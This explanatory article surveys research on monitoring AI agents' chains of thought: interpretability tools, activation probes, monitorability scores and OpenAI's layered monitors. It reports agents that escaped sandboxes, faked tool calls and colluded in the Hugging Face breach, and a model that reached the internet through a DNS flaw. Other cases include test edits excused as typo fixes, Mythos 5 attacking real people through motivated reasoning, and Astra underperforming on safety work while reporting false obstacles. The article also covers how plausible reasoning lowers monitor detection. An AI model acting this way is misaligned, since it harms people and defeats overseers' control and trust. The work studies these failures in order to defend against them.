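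Individual neurons are hard to interpret because each one plays a part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a second, more readable network to imitate part of the first. Many of its 30 million "features" correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or rhyming words, and only a few are active at any time. For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others and the final answer. They then remove the weak connections and group similar features to produce a readable diagram.

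The graph for the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. The graph describes the imitation, so the researchers tested it on the original model. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had worked out the state as a separate step, although it wrote nothing about Texas.

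They then looked at how the model adds 36 and 59, and found two processes running in parallel. One added "something near 36" to "something near 60" and got roughly 92. The other worked out only the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the standard school method.

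Lindsey and colleagues think the difference comes from training, in which the model learned to explain addition by imitating written explanations and learned to do addition by a separate process that gave it no insight into its own method. Its explanation could therefore be wrong without any deception. However, the model wrote the explanation after it had answered, so this example is better evidence about agents' closing reports than about their chains of thought.

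The researchers did examine chains of thought in three other cases. In one, when asked for the square root of 0.64, the model wrote out steps that matched the graph, including its use of the square root of 64. In another, when asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't calculate directly, it claimed to have used a calculator. It didn't have one, and the graph showed no sign of a real calculation, so it was probably guessing.

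In the last case, the model had to multiply this cosine by 5, and the user said he had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model internally divided 4 by 5, wrote 0.8 as the cosine, and multiplied it by 5 to reach the user's answer. The written steps look like an independent calculation that confirms the user's result. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model changed its cosine to fit. When they did the same with the square root, the model still gave the right answer.

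This is the clearest demonstration so far that written steps can run in the opposite direction from the computation. But the researchers chose these examples and had a good idea of what they would find. Their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a small part of what the model was doing. Their graphs also couldn't show why the model paid attention to the user's answer, which is what an investigator would most want to know.

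A more recent paper, *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), tried to connect internal evidence with what the written reasoning admits. It used activation patching, which means copying internal states from one run into another to see how the answer changes. It found almost no correlation between the effect of the patch and whether the model had acknowledged a cue from an authority. The study had only 30 usable cases, nine of which involved a changed answer, so the result doesn't settle the question either way.

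### Words that a model could say but doesn't

Attribution graphs take a lot of work for each prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic published a quicker way to look for unspoken content. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes "verbalizable" representations, which are internal states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it ever does.

To find them, the researchers measured how a tiny change to the numbers at one layer would alter the chance of each possible word appearing next or later in the text. They averaged this over 1,000 varied prompts to identify the internal patterns that generally make the model ready to say a given word, rather than just what it is about to say in one situation. The resulting tool, called the Jacobian lens after the mathematical name for such a table of effects, turns the model's internal state at any point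 into a ranked list of words.

In the first test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" appeared near the top of the list. When the researchers replaced the soccer pattern with the rugby pattern and changed nothing else, the model said it had been thinking of rugby.

That might only show that any pattern connected with rugby would have worked, so the researchers split the model's representation of each concept into the small part that the lens picks out and the much larger remainder. The small part accounted for about 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder and kept the change the same size.

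The lens can also show reasoning that the model doesn't write down. The researchers told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. It copied the sentence normally, but partway through the word "crookedly" the lens showed "nine" at one layer and "seven" at a later one. In safety tests, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" when the model's output didn't mention these ideas. In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, it showed "secretly" and "trick".

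If a chain of thought doesn't mention a concept, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model isn't using it, because a model may use a concept it could report without writing it down. However, these experiments don't measure how often a chain of thought is accurate, and they don't show that the model could report everything that affects its behaviour. The model used the information that an adjective came next both when the researchers asked it to continue a passage and when they asked which part of speech came next, but the lens showed "adjective" only in the second case.

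The lens therefore misses some of the processing that shapes an answer. Its basic form also works only for concepts that fit into a single token. The researchers describe it as approximate and incomplete, so an empty result doesn't rule out problematic reasoning.

### How an activation probe works

An activation probe is trained to detect one property chosen in advance. To build one that detects forbidden changes to software tests, developers might collect, say, 500 runs in which an agent made such a change and 500 in which it didn't. They would then run the agent's text through the model again and record the internal numbers at a chosen layer and token, such as the last token of the reasoning. A simple program would learn how much weight to give each number so that the combined score separates the two groups.

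A real model has thousands of these numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the program learns to double the first number, subtract the second and then subtract 1. A new run with the values 1.5 and 0.5 scores 1.5, which a standard formula converts to a probability of about 82 per cent. A run with 0.2 and 0.9 scores −1.5, or about 18 per cent. The developers choose an alarm threshold and test the probe on runs it wasn't trained on.

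The probe doesn't use the meaning of the text, so it may still work if the agent writes only that an expected value "looks like a typo". It also takes little compute, because the model has already calculated the numbers it uses, so it suits a first screening like OpenAI's. The Jacobian lens's pattern for a word such as "fake" can serve as a probe without any labelled examples.

A probe's weak point is usually its training examples. If all the forbidden changes in the training set happened in long runs, the probe may learn to detect long runs instead of forbidden changes. It can also miss kinds of misconduct that nobody thought to include. An investigator can infer from a high score that a run resembles the bad examples, but not what the agent was trying to do.

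Probes for unfaithfulness are also hard to develop because someone has to know which chains of thought were unfaithful in order to label them. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) used two existing collections of labelled chains from Llama and Qwen models. It compared probes that read a single token with a new method that follows how information develops inside the model during the reasoning. The new method was generally the most accurate, and it also beat a language model that read only the text. A probe that reads a single token may miss the point where the written argument stops matching the internal computation.

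### Cooperation that the reasoning doesn't explain

The same gap appears when agents deal with each other. During the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, some agents seemed to give up their own chance of success to help the group. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that many motives could produce this behaviour. An agent might care about the others, or help them because it expects something in return. They designed experiments to tell such motives apart by changing one fact at a time and watching what the agent does.

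In the simulation, each agent earns credits by completing tasks and pays 10 credits a round to keep running. If its balance falls below zero, it is shut down. The agent chooses between packages of work that affect both its own earnings and another agent's. The researchers vary the description of this other agent, for example calling it a copy with the same history, a model with similar goals, or a model that tends to spend its spare credits on video games.

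Small changes in wording had large effects. GPT-5.6 Sol often agreed to be shut down so that another agent would receive 10,000 credits when the prompt called that agent its "continuation", but almost never when an otherwise identical description called the agent a "fork".

Perrault and Wilder then checked whether a reader could have found the reasons in the text. They compared how the models treated the video-game player and a neutral agent. GPT-5.6 Sol marked every response that cited disapproval of the other agent's spending as a reason. They also looked for mentions of reputation when the models knew that future partners would see their choices. They checked 50 of these labels by hand and agreed with 90 per cent of them.

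Suppose a model helps the neutral agent in 70 per cent of runs and the game player in 40 per cent. If responses that express disapproval account for 24 of those 30 percentage points, the text reveals most of the reason for the difference. This was usually the case for GLM 5.3, the only model whose full chain of thought the researchers could read. GLM 5.3 also treated the game player differently when deciding whether to give up tasks it preferred, but in those decisions its reasoning didn't clearly attribute the difference to the video games.

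The reasoning summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol showed less, and in several settings they understated the change in behaviour or hardly reflected it. Summaries from Claude Fable 5.1 were more informative but also missed some changes. For these two models, outsiders can't tell whether the reason was missing from the raw reasoning or only from the summary.

The environment was plainly artificial, and Perrault and Wilder warn that the models' choices might not carry over to other settings. The mismatch between GLM 5.3's choices and its stated reasons is still informative, because the whole chain of thought was available and the model had not been told to hide anything. Perrault and Wilder recommend running behavioural experiments as well as reading the reasoning. Such experiments need many runs that differ in only one respect, but someone investigating a real incident may have only one record of what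 the agent wrote and did.

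## How much does reading the reasoning help a monitor?

In tests by OpenAI, monitors that read an agent's chain of thought almost always did better than monitors that saw only its actions and final answer. It is harder to say how much the reasoning helps against real misconduct. Many of the tests involve no misconduct, and a monitor in everyday use reads the reasoning together with tool calls and computer logs, so its successes don't show which of these it needed.

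### Three ways to test a monitor

Most of the evidence comes from *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper that Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI released in December 2025 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They built 13 evaluations covering 24 environments, some of which let the agent use tools. Scoring a monitor requires knowing the right answer, which is difficult when the question is why an agent did something. The researchers used three kinds of evaluation to avoid this problem.

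An intervention evaluation works like Anthropic's hint experiments, which OpenAI names as an inspiration. If an agent chooses option B much more often after reading that a professor favours it, a good monitor should find signs of the remark's influence in the chain of thought.

A process evaluation uses a task that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a maths problem that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the methods in advance. If the agent gets the right answer, it must have used one of them, and the monitor has to find the steps in the text.

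An outcome-property evaluation tests whether a monitor can predict, from an agent's reasoning or actions, a property that researchers can check in the result. In one such evaluation, researchers give the agent a programming task with tests that no honest program should be able to pass, because it would have to be impossibly short or fast. If all the tests pass anyway, they conclude that the agent cheated, as the shop's agent did when it changed the expected total.

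The subjects include physics and health questions, racial and gender bias, flattery of the user, and cheating. The suite also includes "neutral" evaluations, in which the model does ordinary work and has nothing to hide.

### Scoring a monitor

The researchers score monitors with G-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The name comes from the geometric mean, which is the square root of that product. Here is an invented example with 1,000 runs, of which 100 contain a violation:

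| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 100 | 60 | 90 |
| False alarms, out of 900 innocent runs | 45 | 45 |
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| True negative rate | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| G-mean² | 0.57 | 0.855 |

A monitor that flagged runs by tossing a coin would score 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so 0.57 is better than chance, but by less than it may seem. The score also treats the two kinds of error alike. A monitor that caught 90 violations but raised 330 false alarms would also score 0.57, but a safety team might strongly prefer it to Monitor A, or find it unusable, depending on how much effort it takes to check each alarm.

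The score also does not depend on how rare violations are. If only 10 runs in 100,000 contained a violation, Monitor B would catch 9 of them and raise about 5,000 false alarms, and it would still score 0.855.

In intervention evaluations, researchers count true positives differently because nobody can tell which answers the hint caused. Suppose an agent answers a question 30 times without a hint and chooses B 6 times, then answers it 30 times with the hint and chooses B 24 times. The hint accounts for at least 18 of the 24 answers, but the agent might have given the other 6 anyway. The monitor therefore gets a true-positive score of 1 if it finds the hint's influence in at least 18 of the 24 chains of thought, whichever 18 they are. If it finds the influence in only 12, it scores 12/18, or about 0.67.

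*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) examines how this calculation falls short of showing whether the hint caused an answer, which is what researchers want to know. That depends on what the model would have done without the hint, which a record of a single run can't show. Like the older hint tests, the method also misses cases in which a hint changes the reasoning but not the answer.

### A correction to the method

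The method is unreliable when a hint has little effect. If the agent chooses B 9 times without the hint and 10 times with it, the hint accounts for only one of the ten answers, so a monitor receives a full score for flagging a single chain of thought. That extra answer may also be due to chance. The original paper included every question on which the hint seemed to have a positive effect, but random variation makes roughly half of all useless hints look slightly effective.

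Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, when they released part of the suite in April. They now split each group of 30 answers at random into 18 and 12. They use the 18 to decide whether the hint's effect is large enough to count, meaning more than 1.96 times its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate varies by chance. They then score the monitor on the other 12. A question may still qualify by luck, but that luck doesn't carry over to the 12 answers used for the score. If fewer than a tenth of the questions qualify, they report no score.

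This correction changed one of the paper's findings. Late in a long reinforcement learning run, monitors had seemed to get worse at detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. When Guan and colleagues read samples from before and after the drop, they found that the later "violations" were often ordinary mistakes, and many weren't the wrong answer the prompt had suggested. Under the new rule, too few questions qualify after about step 600 to calculate a score. So the apparent decline was an artefact, but the corrected data can't show whether a monitor would have caught a model that did sandbag at that stage.

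Other research teams have adapted the method in ways that make their results hard to compare. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that rewards a monitor for finding the hint's influence but doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every answer would get a perfect score. It also averages over all questions with a positive effect, as OpenAI did before April. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) uses G-mean² but drops an evaluation only if the intervention changed behaviour in less than 5 per cent of cases. It also treats monitorability as a property of the model alone, whereas OpenAI attributes it to the model and monitor together.

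### Reasoning compared with actions

OpenAI's researchers gave monitors only an agent's chain of thought, only its actions and final answer, or everything. OpenAI reports that monitors did substantially better with the chain of thought than with actions and answers alone in almost every setting. The company describes most leading reasoning models as fairly, though not perfectly, monitorable. Monitors did very badly on an evaluation called Scruples, which tests whether a model's reasoning reveals that it is telling users what they want to hear.

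Some of the advantage comes from the choice of questions. A monitor that sees only the letter B has almost no evidence about whether a professor's opinion influenced that answer. But when an agent edits a forbidden file, the edit appears in its tool calls, and a monitor can find it without reading the reasoning. An average over the whole suite may therefore overstate how much the reasoning adds when the action itself shows the misconduct.

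Reading the reasoning should help a monitor more when the same action could be innocent or harmful. An agent that deletes a folder may be clearing temporary files or destroying evidence of a mistake, and the command looks the same.

More capable monitors generally did better, as did monitors that reasoned for longer. In tests on o4-mini, monitors improved faster with longer reasoning when they could read the chain of thought. This is encouraging for developers who want to use a weaker but more trusted model to watch a stronger one, because letting the monitor reason for longer on each check can make up for some of its weakness.

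### Length, size and training

Agents that reasoned for longer were usually easier to monitor, but length can't be the whole explanation. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compared Google's Gemma with a version that generates text by diffusion. The diffusion model wrote less reasoning on every evaluation, but monitors did about equally well with both.

To study the effect of model size, OpenAI trained a family of models, using up to about a hundred times as much computing power for some as for others in pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text. It then gave them all the same reinforcement learning on maths, science and programming. The researchers ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared models that performed equally well on standard tests.

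At the same level of performance, a small model that reasoned at length was easier to monitor than a large one that reasoned briefly. This fits the working-memory argument, since a larger network can do more calculation per token and so needs to write less down. A developer could therefore make monitoring easier by replacing a large model with a smaller one that writes more. It would pay for the extra text and might lose a little performance, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". Astra has moved in the opposite direction, with shorter chains of thought.

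The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend well, so some of the differences may be due to chance. They tested the models on the same subjects they had trained them on. They also didn't account for how long users would wait for the smaller model, which could be the deciding factor for a product that has to respond quickly.

OpenAI also tracked monitorability during two of its largest reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. OpenAI warns that this result comes from only two runs and might not hold for much larger ones. *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, which tracked two other models through training, argues that monitorability can improve as a by-product of training that doesn't reward it.

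A developer can also help a monitor by asking the model follow-up questions after a run has finished, and could do this only for runs that already look suspicious. In OpenAI's experiments, the questions helped most when the original reasoning was short, and asking the same question several times helped further. OpenAI calls these results preliminary, and its researchers tried only a few forms of question.

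### Do the scores predict real misconduct?

Critics who had worked with the released evaluations argued in August 2026 that measuring monitorability is still an open problem. In their view, only the outcome-property evaluations test whether a monitor can catch an agent doing something wrong. The hint tests measure how well a model reports what influenced it, and the process tests measure how fully it writes out its steps. A model might do well on both because it has no reason to hide a theorem or a professor's opinion, so high scores are weak evidence of what it would write while stealing a password.

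They also found practical faults in each kind of evaluation. The hint tests use a filter to remove chance effects, which leaves little data. When they ran these tests on three small DeepSeek models, on average 16 to 24 per cent of the questions passed the filter in two of the sets, and only 3 to 5 per cent in the third. The filter also keeps different questions for different models, so a difference in score may reflect the questions rather than the models.

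Process evaluations can measure how often a monitor finds the steps, but not how often it raises a false alarm. When an agent gets a problem wrong, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent tried one of the listed solutions and made a mistake or never tried any of them. The evaluation also counts it as a failure when an agent gets the right answer by a method the experts didn't think of, even if the agent explains that method clearly. Such cases will probably become more common as models get better at mathematics.

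Some of the programming tests that were meant to be impossible can be solved. The evaluators set each limit by reducing the length or running time of a known solution. For one problem, the known solution was 1,317 characters long and they set the limit at 96, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote a correct program of 93 characters. The evaluation labels this run as cheating, so a monitor that correctly finds no cheating loses marks.

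Limits that really are impossible to meet cause a different problem. On another task, the limit was 20 characters. The model decided that this must be a mistake, changed the limit to 2,000 and solved the problem properly. On a strict reading that is a violation, especially if the instructions forbade changes to the tests. But it is a poor proxy for the concealed sabotage that safety teams worry about, and the agent had no way to ask what the user had meant.

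The critics read the successful runs and sorted them by hand. When they counted only hacks without a good excuse, the monitor's score on the program-length tests was about 17 percentage points higher than with the official labels, so the faulty labels had made the reasoning look less useful than it was. On one set of speed tests, the score was zero under every definition that produced one, because the monitor flagged none of the runs. These figures come from one model and a few dozen runs, so they are better evidence about the tests than about monitors in general.

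It is also hard to test a monitor on a well-behaved model, because there is no misbehavior to find. OpenAI left some evaluations out of its public suite because they use private or restricted data, and the suite had only one outcome-property set when *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* used it. The diffusion model never misbehaved on that set, so the paper could not give it a score for outcome-property evaluations, the kind that matters most to the critics. The public suite is still useful for comparing models on simpler matters. For example, *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares a new model with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model of similar size that shows its full chain of thought, and finds that the two perform equally on the process tests.

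Controllability, one of the indirect measures OpenAI has suggested, doesn't solve the problem either. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) ran six of the evaluations on 12 models and compared the scores with how well each model could change its chain of thought on request. The relationship depended on the evaluation and on what the model was asked to change.

OpenAI had already conceded part of this case in its December 2025 announcement, which said that the evaluations might lack realism and that models might recognise them as tests. Guan and colleagues have also defended measuring what a monitor can predict instead of demanding complete faithfulness. They note that a model doing long multiplication may skip the step 2 × 2 = 4, and that a monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work. This answers people who want every step written down, but not the objection that following arithmetic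 is different from detecting misbehaviour.

The critics suggested building a shared collection of real incidents, and OpenAI has done something similar for its own use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) includes tests of its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, as well as audits of current activity. In December, OpenAI described fixed evaluations as one of several ways to measure alignment, along with adversarial audits and monitoring during training and use. Tests on real incidents come closer to what the critics asked for, but outsiders can't repeat them without the same records.

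### OpenAI's monitors at work

The monitoring system that OpenAI described in October has four layers, each of which costs more to run than the one before. The first three are the activation probes, the AI reviewer and the investigating agent. The fourth, used for sensitive work, is a further automated investigation that compares the monitored agent's record with evidence from outside the conversation, such as network logs. This matters because the agents in the July incident faked some of their tool calls, and a monitor that relied on their record alone could have mistaken the fake calls for real ones.

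NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs and its internal coding work don't use the probes, so the AI reviewer is the first check on them. It checks the record at the end of each turn and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work into notes. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face*, the reviewer gets the same context the agent had when it acted. That should help it tell a forbidden edit from a permitted one, since the difference often depends on an instruction the user gave much earlier.

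OpenAI divides the investigation between two kinds of agent. Security investigators look for events that someone may need to stop, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Alignment investigators look for behaviour that researchers should study even if it poses no immediate danger. Urgent security alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, and some automatically pause the work involved.

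OpenAI had already tightened its rules in August. SecurityWeek reports that staff must pause the activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false. OpenAI estimated then that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That gives a developer a reason to limit how much of the record its monitors read, or to look for less computationally demanding ways to decide which parts deserve attention.

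Diario TI says that, for models at least as capable as Astra, the system covers every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment inside OpenAI where the models use tools. Flagged cases from outside customers don't routinely go to OpenAI's human reviewers, but the system can pause some conversations so the user can look at the problem, and business customers can send alerts to their own security staff.

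For this wider use, OpenAI's Astra system card says that the model's own alignment is the main way to avoid harm, and that monitoring is mostly valuable because it shows how leading models misbehave. The post *astra is hard to monitor* quotes this passage and agrees with these priorities, but accuses OpenAI of playing down how much monitorability it has already lost.

### Replaying the July incident

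OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running in the cybersecurity evaluations where the Hugging Face break-in began. The company later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour through its new monitoring system. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff enough time to stop the agents.

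The replay shows that the records contained enough evidence for an early alarm and that OpenAI's current system can recognise it. The system could have failed this test. For example, if nothing in the agents' reasoning or actions had looked suspicious until the final attack, no monitor could have given 30 hours' notice by reading the records.

But OpenAI built the improved system after the incident, knowing what the agents had done. Even if nobody adjusted the monitors to fit this case, its lessons probably influenced what they look for. A different kind of escape would be a harder test. Diario TI also notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the replay.

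A replay of one incident also can't show the false alarm rate. A monitor that flagged every run would have raised the alarm just as early. To judge the system, an outsider would need to know how many harmless runs it flagged over the same period and how many alerts the staff had to investigate each day.

A replay also cannot show how people would have responded to an early alarm, which is useful only if they understand what it means. During the real incident, the agents used Artifactory, a piece of internal software, as a message board so heavily that it stopped working. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* reports that this led to a security investigation and that staff locked the software down, but that OpenAI did not yet understand the scale of what was happening.

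It is also unclear when to start counting the time. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* says that the agents hacked through several systems over two months before they reached Hugging Face. If so, the replay's 30 hours seem to cover only the last part of the incident, and an alert at the earlier intrusions would have been far more useful.

The main difficulty in judging the value of visible reasoning is that the monitors had the agents' reasoning together with their tool calls and other evidence. Some critics think that ordinary security monitoring would have revealed the attack more precisely, and that the reasoning would mostly have repeated what the network data showed. The Artifactory failure gives them some support, since it was a sign of trouble that staff could see without reading the agents' reasoning. But it also shows how easily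 staff can misread such a sign when they don't know what the agents are trying to do. OpenAI could test how much the reasoning helps by running the replay again without the chains of thought and comparing the time of the first alert and the number of false alarms.

An incident in September gives better evidence that the system works, because nobody knew the outcome in advance. During a training run, a model found a way to the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. It exploited a mistake in the setup of DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. Business Today notes that the team could investigate while the run was still going. OpenAI then paused its leading reinforcement learning runs while it improved containment.

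OpenAI itself reported this one real success. We can't tell from it how many escapes the system missed, and a DNS query could show up in network logs as well as in a chain of thought.

### What investigators got from the transcripts

An investigator has more time than a monitor and asks a different question. When Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), it was already known that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The three investigators wanted to know how the agents had worked together and why. According to ITPro, the available material included over 70,000 notes and messages between agents and more than a thousand chains of thought.

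Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one agent whose chain of thought included the line "We should obey collective". The agent then delayed, but other agents apparently persuaded it to try an experiment that would make it fail its own task. An investigator with only a log of the agent's actions would see a pause and then an experiment that went badly for the agent, and might think it had made a mistake. The chain of thought suggests that the agent was deferring to the group, and the other agents' messages show that they pressured it.

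Without the messages, the line about the collective would be hard to interpret, so the transcripts were most useful to the investigators in combination with other records. The transcripts can't establish an agent's motive, because its stated reasons may explain only part of what it does, as in Perrault and Wilder's cooperation experiments.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI let the investigators examine only the week of the Hugging Face attack and allowed them into its offices for only a few days in July and August. OpenAI's own technical report covered the full two months, but in less depth. In it, OpenAI also claimed that guardrails it already uses in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe.

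The three investigators didn't have time to read most of the records themselves. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, because a manual analysis would have been "completely infeasible". They found such agents unreliable at this work. They didn't notice the model lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it. Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from the model this time but expects that to change.

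The agents' reasoning made the investigation possible, but there was so much of it that the investigators had to depend on an AI to read it. Wijk's main complaint, quoted in The Indian Express, was that this AI was "very credulous" and often accepted the reasoning of the agents it was supposed to be investigating.

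## Can a plausible explanation mislead the monitor?

A plausible explanation can probably mislead the monitor. In a test OpenAI published in November 2026, an AI monitor missed 19 per cent of violations when it read only a record of an agent's actions, and 51 per cent when it also read the agent's full reasoning. The cause of the extra misses is unknown, but the reasoning may have made the violations sound acceptable. That would be a problem because, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), one leading AI agent typically monitors another by reading both its actions and the text it uses to plan them.

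### Evidence and advocacy in the same text

A monitor reads the chain of thought for evidence, such as which files the agent has found and what it is about to do. The same text, often the same sentence, also contains the agent's justification for doing it.

Suppose a monitor checks the shop's tax test and reads only the programmer's instruction and the agent's tool calls. The programmer said not to change the tests, and the agent changed 11.99 to 12.00 in a test, so this is an easy case. Now suppose the monitor also reads the agent's reasoning: "The expected value looks like a typo. They want the tests left alone so that nobody weakens them, and fixing a typo doesn't weaken anything." The edit is the same, but the monitor may now let the run pass if it judges that the agent had a good reason.

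A monitor should sometimes accept a plausible explanation. The agent that changed an impossible 20-character limit to 2,000 had an excuse that many people would accept, and a monitor that ignored all such reasons would raise more false alarms. But a bad excuse can sound as plausible as a good one. The typo excuse in the tax example is false, and the monitor can find that out only by calculating the tax itself.

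An agent can mislead the monitor without intending to. An argument that leads one model to break a rule may also convince a similar model that reads it. Researchers are also studying whether agents can persuade monitors on purpose.

### UK AISI's test

In a UK AISI test, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of the older GPT-6 Astra for violations, according to Exame. It caught 81% of the records with a violation when it read only the actions, and 49% when it also read the full chain of thought. The test was a simulated security exercise with no real systems, and OpenAI published the result in the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra.

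Exame notes that OpenAI doesn't say in the card how many records the comparison used or why the monitor did worse. If the monitor read the same records once under each condition, the smallest number of records that gives both percentages is 37, with 7 misses under one condition and 19 under the other. Even in a test that small, the difference would be about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But a few dozen similar runs of one simulation would be weak evidence about other settings.

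Exame's report also gives no false alarm rate. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning might flag fewer violations simply because it flags fewer runs overall, which some safety teams would welcome. However, a drop in false alarms is unlikely to make up for the additional violations missed here. Even if reading the reasoning removed every false alarm, the monitor's G-mean² would be 0.49. Without the reasoning, it would score higher unless it wrongly flagged at least about 40 per cent of the runs without violations.

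The monitor's failures could have causes other than persuasion. A forbidden command may take up one line, and the monitor may overlook it among pages of reasoning. The agent may also have written that nothing in the exercise was real, which would be true in a simulation, and the monitor might have decided that no harm was done. Researchers could test these explanations by cutting the agent's justifications from the records and, separately, cutting the same amount of other text. If the monitor improved only when the justifications were cut, persuasion would be the better explanation.

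This result differs from OpenAI's own tests, in which reading the reasoning almost always helped. Many of those tests covered things that actions can't show, whereas in UK AISI's exercise the actions alone were enough to catch 81% of violations. Reading the reasoning could therefore add less in that exercise, and there were more chances for a plausible explanation to make the monitor dismiss a violation. Zvi, who went through the GPT-6.2 card, concludes that monitors that see both actions and reasoning can still catch specific attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

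UK AISI uses this kind of monitor to count how often models cheat in its cybersecurity tests. The monitor is automated and reads all of a model's reasoning and actions. The tests require the model to hack a simulated system while staying within set rules. Permitted and forbidden steps can look much alike, so the monitor may rely heavily on the model's stated intention to tell them apart. If excuses lower the catch rate in these tests too, AISI is undercounting how often models cheat.

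### Shared blind spots

UK AISI also warns of correlated failure, in which a monitor tends to fail in the same cases as the agent it watches. Models from the same family may share blind spots because their developer trained them in similar ways. An argument that leads GPT-6 Astra to act wrongly may also lead GPT-6.2 Astra, as its monitor, to excuse the action.

The same problem can undo the benefit of adding a second monitor. Suppose two monitors each miss 20 violations in 100. If their misses are unrelated, only about 4 violations will get past both. If they miss the same 20, the second monitor uses more compute without catching anything the first one missed.

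Shared blind spots don't fully explain the 51 per cent miss rate, though. The monitor and the agent came from the same model family in both conditions, yet the monitor missed only 19 per cent when it saw only the actions. So if shared blind spots are the cause, they must affect how the monitor judges reasons more than how it judges actions. Repeating the comparison with another company's model as the monitor would help test this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked the institute to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's models.

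METR's investigators had a related problem when GPT-5.6 Sol too readily accepted claims by the Hugging Face agents, some of which ran on the same model. Another company's model might have accepted them just as readily, so this isn't clear evidence of correlated failure either.

### Excuses that the agent may believe

An agent can produce a misleading justification without planning to deceive anyone. In August 2026, UK AISI caught agents running on Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, trying to get malicious code into software outside the test, then creating fake accounts to pressure a person into approving the code. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how the institute tried to find out why.

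The researchers gave Mythos 5 a standard summary of what it had done so far. They then either let it continue or asked it whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. When asked, the model agreed that it would be, but attacked anyway. When they rewrote the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, it attacked just as often. It justified the attacks by wrongly concluding that its targets were simulated.

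The model's mistakes all went in the same direction. It never wrongly argued that a target was real, which a merely confused model should sometimes do. The institute calls this motivated reasoning, meaning that the model tends to reason towards whatever conclusion lets it continue the task. Mythos 5 did this more often than less capable Anthropic models.

A monitor that accepted the explanation that the targets were simulated would mistake an attack for an exercise. The institute's experiment didn't test whether a monitor would accept it. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

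Zvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI's report of a less dramatic case, in which Astra added unnecessary preparatory steps to safety research, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. In most of these sessions, its chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do poor work, and OpenAI's monitors didn't flag the behaviour as misalignment.

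The researchers measured the effect with matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10 per cent of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the task was framed as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was framed as capabilities research. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams said of the results that there was no evidence Astra was underperforming strategically. He suggested that it might find the tasks dubious but not want to refuse openly.

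Software projects often run into real obstacles, so a monitor has little reason to doubt an agent that reports one. But the false reports may not be why the monitors missed the behaviour. The monitors may have been looking for dangerous actions, and slow or poor work can easily escape such a search. According to Zvi's post on the newer card, OpenAI has since found the opposite fault as well, with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

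### Human reviewers

People who review an agent's code may make the same mistake as an AI monitor. The Oxford and SaferAI analysis that Help Net Security reported in June 2026 concludes that the agent's own account makes the review less independent. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that a person's judgement stays close to the first figure or account they receive. According to the analysis, it is likely to affect even a sharp reviewer.

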